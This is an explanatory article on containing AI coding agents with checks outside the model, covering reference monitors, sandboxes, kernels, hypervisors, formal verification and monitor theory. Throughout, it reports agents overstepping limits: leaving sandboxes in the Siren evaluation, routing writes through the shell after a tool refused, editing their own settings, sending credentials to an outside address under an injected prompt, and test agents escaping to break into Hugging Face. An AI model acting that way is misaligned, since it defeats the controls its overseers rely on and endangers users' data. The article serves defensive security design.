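# Permission limits enforced outside a learned system, and the operations that relax them

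## Why a learned system needs permission checks outside itself

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, change a file or send a message, and the software executes them. Agents write and test code, read mail and operate business software, often for long stretches without a person watching each step. Whoever runs an agent has to limit what it can do, and can put the limit either in the model's instructions or in the software around the model.

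A developer can write "do not touch files outside this folder" into the instructions that a language model reads before it starts work, and the model will usually comply. But a language model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training, so no rule given to it is certain to hold. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce the limit more reliably. It can compare each tool call with a list of permitted actions and refuse to execute any call that the list does not cover, so files outside the folder stay unchanged whatever text the model produces.

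A coding agent on a developer's laptop might have a workspace folder, where it may read and write files, and a shell, the command line through which it runs other programs. The shell runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Programs in the sandbox can connect only to destinations on an allowlist, which has one entry, a package server that supplies software libraries. A settings file records these limits. When the agent asks for something beyond them, an approval prompt appears and the developer clicks yes or no. Claude Code, the coding agent described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, has most of these parts, though its sandbox restricts reading files less.

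### Subjects, objects and rights

The vocabulary for such limits is much older than agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret and unclassified data side by side and serve people with different clearances, and it commissioned a study from the consultant James P. Anderson and a panel of specialists. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, used the word subject for anything that can make a request, such as a user or a running program, and the word object for anything a request can act on, such as a file, a device or another program. A right is permission for one subject to perform one kind of operation on one object. Anderson set these out in a grid that he took from Scott Graham and Peter Denning, with subjects down the side, objects along the top and rights in the cells. For the coding agent the grid might look like this:

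| | Workspace files | Other files | Package server | Rest of the network | Settings file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | none | connect | none | read (and write?) |
| Developer | read, write | read, write | connect | connect | read, write |

The policy is the set of rules that determine which requests are allowed. Here, it consists of the grid and any rules about who may change the grid. The question mark in the agent's row is a problem because an agent that can write to the settings file can, in principle, rewrite its own row.

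A policy also depends on more than the code that does the checking. The operating system, the sandbox and the processor have to work too. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the policy fails if the component fails. If a policy holds only as long as a language model follows an instruction, the model is part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

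### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson's main worry was a person who already had legitimate access to the computer and could write programs for it. Against such a person he proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. He attached three requirements to it:

- It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the check itself.
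- It must be tamperproof, because a check that a user or program can alter establishes nothing.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

He then applied them to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not be relied on as the check, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

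A rule in a prompt does worse than GCOS III. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied Anderson's three requirements to the defences that agents use now, and found that rules in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) meet none of them. Such a rule works only when the model follows it, and when the model does not, nothing checks the tool call before it runs. The rule can also be tampered with, because it sits in the same stream of text as the web pages and files the agent reads, and a sentence in one of those can override it. Nor can it be verified, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect as they would a short program. Li and colleagues gave methods that train a model to rank the developer's instructions above other text partial credit on the first requirement and none on the other two.

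This argument concerns where enforcement happens, and Li and colleagues report no attack success rates. A reader could accept it and still ask whether the place of enforcement matters if the model follows its rules nearly every time.

### How much the defences inside a model leak

The best-measured failure is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads to make it act for the attacker instead of the user. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with a single attempt succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. The success rate rose to about 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt each one to earlier results.

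Persistence alone could account for the rise from the first number to the second, since a hundred independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would produce at least one success about 9.5% of the time. An attacker has many chances to try when an agent reads web pages, mail and other people's code all day.

Newer figures come from a different benchmark and aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.7. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. So success rates are falling quickly, at least for Anthropic's models. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*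 reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios in a test of agents that operate a web browser.

A perfect score in an attack test is hard to interpret. Anderson had a low opinion of such testing because a team that fails to break in has shown only that the system's security is unknown. Results also vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time (57.1% with additional safeguards). An operator who had seen only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk in the graphical interface. Even a 2% failure rate, which would be excellent for a spam filter, is poor for the only safeguard that stops a company's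 credentials from leaving a laptop.

### Misbehaviour and attack

Injection figures cover only cases with an adversary. An agent can also overstep its limits without one. The two threats need separate measurements because training that reduces one may do little for the other.

An attacker usually steers a model through a web page, document or tool output that it reads, but can also do so through the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model assess actions largely by what the user wants, and as far as the model could tell, the user had asked for this. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have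 worked, either a network that blocks the transfer or a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

A model that misbehaves unprompted is usually trying to finish its task. Anthropic says its models have left a sandbox to complete a job and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. On 24 November 2026 it published an evaluation of this tendency called Siren, which gave Claude models routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside, in more than 1,700 scenarios. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models reached outside the sandbox, tried to, or looked outside it in 21–32% of the scenarios, but rarely misused what they found.

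In Siren, departures from the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the researchers described the sandbox in the model's instructions and added six rules about it, Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports. With these instructions, recent models left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but an older one, Claude Mythos 5, still left in nearly a quarter. Written rules are clearly worth having, but the remaining rate of departures depends on the model, and the rules themselves don't limit it.

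The Siren rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes that the researchers switched off the products' own safeguards and that the models often suspected a test, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 67% of scenarios. Anthropic cannot tell whether that suspicion explains some of the models' restraint.

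The cause makes no difference to a check outside the model. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, neither an attacker nor an over-eager model can send them anywhere. Anderson (1972) made a similar point about people in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. The system had to contain foreign agents and disgruntled users alike, so Anderson preferred the term "malicious user", which avoided arguments over which one somebody was.

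### How an agent differs from ordinary untrusted code

Engineers already know how to run code they do not trust. A web browser does it on nearly every page by giving the page's scripts almost no rights. Agents can be treated the same way, up to a point.

A coding agent needs more authority than a script on a web page. The script can do its job without opening the user's files, but the agent has to edit source code, run programs and install libraries to be of much use. Pressure to widen the agent's access also grows as models improve. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine.

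An ordinary program's instructions are fixed before it runs, so hostile data can take control of it only by exploiting a bug. Hostile text can take control of an agent without a bug, because agents are designed to act on text. The developer's rules, the user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools all reach the same model, which, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart. By default, any action the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

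An agent also tries something else when a check stops it. A conventional program whose request fails will normally report an error or follow whatever fallback its author wrote. Li and colleagues tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, whose file-writing tool refuses to write outside the workspace. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell without any attacker involved, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. Anthropic's own documentation for managed agents warns that an agent may try another path after it meets a block, and that the model's behaviour does not count as a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). The placement of a check therefore matters a great deal, because one that covers most paths may fail within minutes against an agent, even if it might never fail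 against a program that uses only one of those paths.

### Operations that relax the limits

Within a working day, the coding agent will usually need something that a fixed set of limits doesn't allow. It may need a library that the package server does not carry, its access token may expire, or the bug may be in a neighboring folder that it isn't allowed to open. Designers therefore build in ways to widen the limits. A relaxing operation is a permitted action that widens what some party may do. It involves no flaw in the check, which may work perfectly before and after.

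Anderson expected authorizations to change often, so he thought the programs that alter them would probably belong in the same small core as the check itself, under the same scrutiny. Agent designs have often been less strict about these programs. How much that matters depends on whether the agent, a service acting for it, or an approver relaxes the limits.

Sometimes the agent can relax its own limits. If the coding agent can write to its settings file, it can add a second server to the allowlist. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) and Gemini CLI could each write to their own settings file in five runs out of five when running in a mode that bypasses approval. They did not test whether the software then adopted the change. If it does, the limits last only as long as the model doesn't change them, which makes the model part of the trusted computing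 base.

A service can also widen an agent's access by using rights that the agent lacks. If the package server will fetch a library from any address a client names, the agent can obtain material from the whole network even though its row in the grid has not changed. The service may also be part of the product. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and a persuasive injected prompt can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, had no such process, so no component had the authority to grant an exception.

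The last party that can relax a limit is an approver, either the developer at the prompt or a second model standing in for the developer. The agent can only submit a request. But the approver has to judge a command that the agent wrote, and if an attacker is steering the agent, the attacker has influenced that command too.

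## Where the check sits: tools, processes, kernels and virtual machines

Suppose the coding agent concludes that the bug it is looking for is in the neighbouring folder, and asks to change a file there, which the policy does not allow. The request passes through up to four pieces of software before it reaches the disk, and any of them could block the change: the tool that the agent calls, the sandbox around the process that carries out the write, the operating system's kernel, and a hypervisor, if the agent runs in a virtual machine. Each has different information about the write.

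| Checkpoint | What it sees | What it misses | Code that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-writing tool | The path, the new text, often the user's request | Writes through any other tool | The tool, every other tool that can write, and all the software below |
| Process sandbox | Which process is asking, and for what operation | The reason for the write | The program that sets up the sandbox, and the kernel |
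| Kernel | The actual file and the user account behind the request | Whether the agent or the developer is using that account | The kernel |
| Hypervisor | Numbered blocks on a virtual disk | Files, folders and their names | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the processor |

### The tool

The agent's file-writing tool receives a path and the file's new contents. A check in the tool has more information than a check anywhere else. It can compare the path with the workspace, inspect the new contents and take the user's request into account. A rule such as "update the version number in this file and leave the rest alone" is practical to enforce here, whereas a check in the kernel would register only a write to a permitted file.

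The check still has to determine where the path leads. A path that starts in the workspace can lead outside it, and a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can redirect a write to a place that does not appear in the path. Careful code can handle both cases. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's file tool did so even in the mode that bypasses approval.

However, the tool can check only the writes it performs itself. The coding agent also has a shell, and one shell command can start the project's tests, which start a script, which writes a file. The shell tool receives only the first command, not a list of what it will trigger. It could reject commands that look dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict from a command what the program it starts will do. Designers can't remove the shell either, because a coding agent has to run its code to find out whether it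 works. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this limitation of tool-level checks as a reason to enforce limits in the operating system.

### What agents took over from operating systems

Li and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems shows how common such gaps are. They listed 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 areas such as files, networking and user identity, and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. Using textbooks rather than known attacks on agents allowed them to include protections that nobody had yet thought to ask for.

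| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 11 | Works essentially as it does in an operating system |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another path avoids |
| Missing | 65 | Li and colleagues found no counterpart |
| Changed | 14 | The function exists but behaves differently; for example, resuming a session restores its text and not its state |

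Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over, only four are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and its host. Li and colleagues consider the degraded group the most dangerous, because a system with a degraded protection still looks protected. This group includes the path check in a file tool.

The totals are a rough measure. The researchers judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms from their own reading of documentation and design. The count also weights every mechanism equally, so a missing debugger counts as much as missing privilege levels. And an agent runs on an operating system that already has most of these protections, so it may not need its own copy of each. This argument holds if the aim is to protect the laptop from the agent, but it is weaker inside the agent, where the operating system cannot distinguish a developer's instruction from a sentence on a web page.

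Li and colleagues then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Each run took place in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three products used the same model. In some runs a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of the model's output. In others the model made its own decisions, and each of these tests was repeated five times. Five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so the researchers claimed only that they had seen no exceptions.

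The main finding was that the checks applied to individual tools and not to the whole process. In the mode that bypasses approval, a shell command could write outside the workspace in all three products, including Gemini CLI, whose file tool refused the same write. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address first, but a shell command reached an internal machine in all three products.

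When the real model controlled the agents, Codex CLI's agent reached that machine in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each product supplies. An operator who saw only Claude Code's five clean runs might have attributed them to a barrier that did not exist.

The experiments used the bypass mode, which developers select to switch protections off. In other modes, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the kernel, and Claude Code asks for approval. The experiments therefore show that a check in one tool gives little protection on its own, but not that these products cannot confine an agent.

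Several other experiments found the same weakness outside file handling. In all 45 runs, sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) could write outside the workspace exactly when their parent could. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the task's process kept running. None of the three products checked the integrity of a saved session before resuming it, so an inserted record reached the model as a message from the user.

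Of the 25 tested mechanisms, 16 behaved as predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues argue that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of all 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This is only a rough estimate because they chose the tested mechanisms deliberately rather than at random.

### The process sandbox

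A process is a running program with its own area of memory. It cannot write to the disk directly and has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel for an operation such as opening a file, writing to it or starting another program. On an ordinary Linux system the kernel grants these requests according to the user account the process runs under, so the agent's shell can do nearly anything the developer can.

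Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program exercises merely by running under some identity, without naming which right it means to use. Lecture slides from the Barkhausen Institut, a German research institute, list it among the architectural weaknesses of ordinary processes, because nothing limits which parts of the kernel's interface a process may call. Li and colleagues found an example in all three products, where one process could read settings, including secret keys, held by another process of the same user.

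A process sandbox restricts a process, and every program the process starts inherits the restrictions. The same limits apply to a shell, the tests it runs and any script those tests start. If a product sandboxes only shell commands and runs its file tool outside the sandbox, the file tool needs its own check.

Linux has several features for building such a sandbox. Namespaces give a group of processes a private version of something the whole machine normally shares. If a process has a private file tree containing only the workspace and the necessary system libraries, its write to the neighbouring folder fails because that folder isn't in the tree. Other namespaces do the same for the process list and network devices. A container is largely a set of namespaces.

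Another part, seccomp, filters system calls. Once a process installs a filter, it cannot remove it, and the kernel rejects any call that the filter does not allow. Seccomp does little directly to stop the unwanted write, because when a process asks to open a file, the filter receives the memory address of the path and cannot read the path itself. But seccomp can forbid system calls that the agent never needs, which leaves an attacker less kernel code to probe for bugs.

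A process sandbox allows any write that its rules permit, regardless of the write's purpose. Some writes inside the workspace can have effects outside it. Coding agents often keep configuration files in the workspace, and programs outside the sandbox may later read those files and act on them. NVIDIA therefore considers it mandatory to block both writes outside the workspace and writes to configuration files in any location.

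### The kernel

The kernel enforces the restrictions that namespaces and seccomp describe. It follows the path to a file, checks the file's permissions and any sandbox rules, and performs the write if they allow it. All ordinary disk writes, from any program on the machine, go through the kernel, so a check there comes much closer to Anderson's "always invoked" requirement than a check in a tool.

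Ordinary file permissions cannot separate the agent from the developer if both use the same account. Giving the agent its own account fixes that, and NVIDIA recommends it where possible. The kernel still can't distinguish a permitted write that serves the user's request from one that serves an attacker's.

The bigger difficulty is the kernel's size. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the GCOS III supervisor, which Anderson already thought too large to analyse. Much of this is drivers that any one machine never loads, but the rest is still very large. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in a system call that the sandbox allows may give an attacker control of the host and every container on it.

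Li and colleagues nevertheless graded sandboxes on the host as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements, including verification. They asked whether someone could check the policy in advance, which is possible for a rule such as "no writes outside this folder". But Anderson's verification requirement applies to the mechanism that enforces the rule, and a Linux container doesn't meet it.

One response is to put a second kernel between the agent's software and the host kernel. Google's gVisor runs as an ordinary process and does a kernel's job for the software inside it. When the agent's shell makes a system call, gVisor handles the call itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host kernel. gVisor can reach only the host files that a separate helper process makes available. To break out, an attacker would have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the narrow part of the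 host kernel that gVisor uses. System calls are slower under gVisor, and some programs do not run properly. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, an example from the gVisor project, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents, each in its own gVisor sandbox, and put the supporting services in sandboxes as well.

### The hypervisor

A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. If the coding agent runs in a virtual machine, that machine's kernel, called the guest kernel, turns the agent's write into changes to numbered blocks on a virtual disk. The hypervisor receives the block numbers but no information about folders, so it cannot apply a rule about a folder.

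The policy at this level is therefore mostly a choice of what to connect. If the neighbouring folder isn't on the virtual disk, the agent cannot change it, even if it takes full control of the guest kernel. This guarantee is strong but inconvenient for a developer who wants to work on the same files as the agent. The usual remedy is to share a host folder with the virtual machine. A service on the host then receives requests for named files, and the safety of the neighbouring folder again depends on code that interprets paths.

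This design's main attraction is that it removes the guest kernel from the trusted computing base for protecting the host. The host relies instead on the hypervisor, the processor's support for virtualization, and the software that emulates disks, network cards and screens. A general-purpose virtual machine may offer dozens of these emulated devices, each of which processes data that the guest supplies.

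### Between the check and the use

A system can perform a harmful write after a check has approved a harmless one, if something changes in between. Suppose a monitor checks that the path in the agent's request leads into the workspace and approves the write. Before the kernel acts, another process changes where the path leads. The kernel then looks up the path again and writes to the neighbouring folder. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw.

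A sandbox called Janus used system-call interposition. The kernel paused a process at each sensitive system call, a separate monitoring program decided whether to allow the request, and the kernel then carried on. The monitor and the kernel interpreted the request separately, at different moments, and an attacker could exploit any difference between their interpretations. Tal Garfinkel described this problem in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), after several rounds of work on Janus.

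Such differences had causes other than timing. A monitor has to track facts that the kernel also holds, such as which folder a process is working in, and its copy can become inaccurate. Designers also overlooked indirect routes to a resource, so the monitor checked one system call but not another that reached the same file. Even a correct refusal could do harm, because a program written to give up its privileges may keep running with them if the sandbox denies the request.

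Two of these problems recurred in Gemini CLI. The shell provided a way around the file tool's check, and the model usually turned to the shell after the file tool refused a request.

The general solution is to combine the check and the use into a single step. In a later design called Ostia, Garfinkel and two colleagues had the monitor open the file and hand the open file to the process, so the path was followed only once. Landlock, a newer part of Linux, lets a process give up access to everything except certain folders, and the kernel applies the rule as it opens the file. Seccomp avoids the problem by not letting filters read paths, so a filter cannot distinguish one folder from another.

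For an agent the gap can last minutes. It reads a file, works on the problem and then writes a new version based on what it read, and the developer may have saved changes to the file in the meantime. In Li and colleagues' scripted tests, Claude Code's own file tool detected that its copy was out of date and rejected the write. The file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer version, as did a shell command under all three products. In all 99 valid runs with a real model, the developer's changes survived because the model read the file again first or only added to the end of it. As with the model that never tried the network, this result depended on the model's behavior, and a different model might behave differently.

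### Flaws in the enforcing code

A correct policy does not help if an attacker can exploit a bug in the code that enforces it. Capable AI models have found flaws in ordinary sandboxes and virtual machines. Agent operators therefore have to consider how much code their containment depends on and how quickly they fix flaws in it.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products for running code from AI systems, on measures that include how much of the host an attacker can reach, the history of published flaws and the speed of fixes. The products fall into three types: containers, kernels that run as ordinary programs (as gVisor does), and microVMs, which are virtual machines with most of the usual devices removed. The types differed clearly on every architectural measure, while products of the same type did not. According to the study, products should not be ranked on any single measure.

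A more ambitious approach is to prove that the enforcing code is correct. The best-known case is seL4, a small kernel that manages memory, runs programs, passes messages between them and controls which resources each program may use. Ordinary programs outside the kernel handle files and most device drivers. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported the proof in 2009, when the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including developing the tools and methods.

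They began with a precise mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to every possible request. They then proved, with a program that checked each step, that the C code never does anything the description does not allow. This rules out whole classes of bug, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or never finishing a request. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors. It also showed that the kernel prevents a program from changing or reading data without the authority to do so.

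These results assume that the processor works as specified, and so do the small pieces of assembly code and start-up code that the original proof left out. Devices that can write to memory on their own need separate control. The proof about reading data does not cover timing, so one program might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes. Whoever sets up the system also has to grant the right permissions, because seL4 will enforce the initial setup even if it mistakenly gives the agent access to the neighbouring folder.

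seL4 also has no built-in notion of files or folders. To protect individual files, a designer has to add a file service on top, which becomes part of the trusted computing base for any rule about files. To run the coding agent's usual tools, the designer would probably put a complete copy of Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The proof would then help to isolate that virtual machine from others on the same computer, but the agent's sandbox inside it would still depend on Linux.

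A small trusted base is still useful despite these limits because it reduces the damage from the bugs that remain. A designer can keep the complicated rules in the tool, which has the information needed to apply them, and use a much smaller mechanism below it to restrict what the agent can reach if those rules fail. A mistake in the file tool might then damage the workspace but not the developer's other files.

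### Whether a sandbox is enough

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents left their sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident started a debate about whether sandboxes can contain capable agents at all.

Some commentators blame poorly built sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells coding environments, argues that many sandboxes are easy to leave because their builders omitted basic access controls. He writes that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence partly supports it. Green (2026), a cryptographer who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, recounts in the post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw a warning sign in late May and did not act until July. The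 team then rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. An unpatched kernel is a maintenance failure that any security review should catch.

The same TechRadar article recommends a scale for telling good sandboxes from bad ones. No enforcement scores 0, and limits that the confined program could ignore score 1. Limits that the program cannot bypass but an operator could reconfigure score 2. Limits that the kernel enforces and nobody can undo once they apply score 3, and structural limits score 4. The scale is useful for catching the worst designs, but it grades the kind of enforcement and not the quality of the code, so a sandbox on an unpatched kernel could still score 3.

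Others doubt that better configuration will be enough. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote "It won't work" when introducing a test by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm concluded more narrowly that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface (code that an attacker can reach) to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. According to a passage that a reader quoted below Schneier's post, the tester also tried Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor designed to expose as little code as possible. The agent froze the machine but did not get out, though the tester thought that it might have escaped with more time.

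The doubters' best argument is that a checklist can't include a flaw nobody has found. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that neither OpenAI nor its software supplier had known of the flaw that let the agents out (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*, CNN). She advised isolating test models more strictly, perhaps by having engineers travel to a data centre and plug in directly, and keeping a manual way to cut the network.

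The two camps differ more in tone than in substance. Neither defends an ordinary virtual machine with an open network connection, and both would accept a small, well-maintained mechanism with fewer connections. They disagree about how much confidence such a mechanism deserves, and one time-limited test against Firecracker cannot settle that. The answer also depends on the job, since an evaluation of hacking skills can run with no network at all, but the coding agent needs its package server.

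James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks both the software and the hardware have to change. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposed a hypervisor for models that may be actively trying to escape. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens recalled that even a year earlier, some people had dismissed such work as a defence against science fiction.

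An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests. Its work leaves traces in shared parts of the processor, and a guest can sometimes infer secrets from them by timing operations. Guillotine would give the hypervisor its own cores and memory, with no physical connection through which the model's cores could read them. The model's cores also could not directly access storage or network devices. To write a file, the model would leave a request in a shared area of memory and signal a hypervisor core, which would examine the request, carry it out if acceptable and return the result. Each such channel would be a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it.

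This arrangement removes much of the work that makes ordinary hypervisors complicated, such as sharing a core among several guests. Mickens and colleagues argue that the remaining software should be formally verified, as seL4 was.

Guillotine also gives unusual attention to the operations that relax the limits. It has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to physical destruction of the hardware. The hypervisor software can move the system to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but at least five must agree to relax it. A model that had manipulated three administrators could therefore get itself shut down but not released. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

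The Guillotine paper describes a design and reports no working system or measurements. The design's weakest part may be the detector that decides when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues place the detector in the trusted computing base but don't specify how it works. If it is another learned component, the policy again depends on a model. Separate cores ensure that every request reaches the hypervisor, but they don't help it decide which requests are acceptable. Guillotine's controls also apply only to the computer that runs the model, which for the coding agent would usually be in a supplier's data centre. The request to change the neighbouring folder would leave that computer as ordinary output, so the developer's laptop would still have to refuse it.

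Even if each agent were perfectly isolated, agents could still influence each other through the services they share. Green, quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Guillotine's hypervisors would refuse direct connections from one another to stop models from working together, but agents that can read from and write to the same cache could work together without a direct connection.

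## What can be proved when permissions are allowed to change

A check that no process can bypass still enforces only its current policy, and operations that relax permissions change that policy while the system runs. A designer can use mathematics to determine which policies a monitor could enforce by watching a program's actions, and sometimes to prove that no sequence of permitted changes will ever give an agent a particular right.

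### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before a step that would violate the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system checks work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different input.

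Schneider showed that a policy has to meet three conditions before such a monitor can enforce it:

- The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has violated the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
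- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. Informally, it is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Write P(σ) for "the run σ complies with the policy" and σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: ¬P(σ[..i]τ)

In words, every violating run has an opening stretch that no continuation τ can turn into a compliant run.

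"The agent never writes outside the workspace" is a safety property, because the violation is complete at the moment of the write. "The agent eventually gets access to the test server" is not, because access might still come however long the agent has waited. A ban on secrets influencing outgoing messages is not a safety property either, because telling whether a password influenced a message requires knowing what the program would have sent in another run with a different password.

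A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, and the theorem does not imply that it can. For example, "No user waits longer than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the program doesn't end a user's wait.

Schneider also gave a way to write such policies down, called a security automaton. It has a set of states, at least one of which is a starting state, and a list of transitions from state to state. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. If the program's next step matches a transition, the monitor allows the step and updates the state. If no transition matches, the monitor halts the program. One small automaton forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file:

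| Current state | Next step reads a file | Next step sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, change to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

This automaton is easy to check, but it works only if "sends a message" covers every way of sending one. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways, some deep in the system. The shell was one such overlooked route in the agents Li and colleagues tested. The program must also be unable to change the automaton's state or transitions.

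### Monitors that edit a program's actions

Agent products usually refuse a forbidden call and let the agent carry on. Schneider considered monitors that could notify the program in this way as well as halt it, and concluded that they could enforce no more policies than monitors that can only halt it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more capable monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action without stopping the program and can insert actions of its own.

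Whether edit automata can enforce more policies than halting monitors depends on what counts as enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues required that all observable behavior comply with the policy, and that a run which already complies keep its meaning. Their strictest standard also requires the monitor to let each action of a compliant run through before it processes the next one. Under that standard, if the program can attempt any actions in any order, edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties, as halting monitors do. This result applies well to an agent, because a language model can request any tool calls in any order.

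A looser standard requires only that the monitor's output be equivalent to what the program tried to do. Under this standard, an edit automaton can enforce any policy that applies to each run separately, provided a computer can check whether a finite run complies. The automaton holds back actions until the sequence so far complies, then releases them together.

Ligatti and colleagues gave the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. A customer who takes apples before paying violates the rule, but a later payment repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can delay the taking until the matching payment arrives. Similarly, a monitor could delay a coding agent's change to the main version of a program until the tests have passed. But it can't delay reading a file, because the agent needs the contents before it can choose its next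 action. Ligatti and colleagues thought the strict standard was usually the right one for actions that must return a result at once, so editing adds power mainly for actions that can wait.

The 2003 analysis assumed that every program eventually stops. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended it to programs that may run forever. They showed how to build an edit automaton to enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property, in which an endless run complies exactly when it complies at infinitely many points along the way. The monitor can release the actions it has held back at each of these points. This class includes every safety property and some others, such as a rule that every purchase is eventually paid for.

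### Permitted calls that add up to harm

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that are each permitted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, lists this among the features that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on models that only answer questions.

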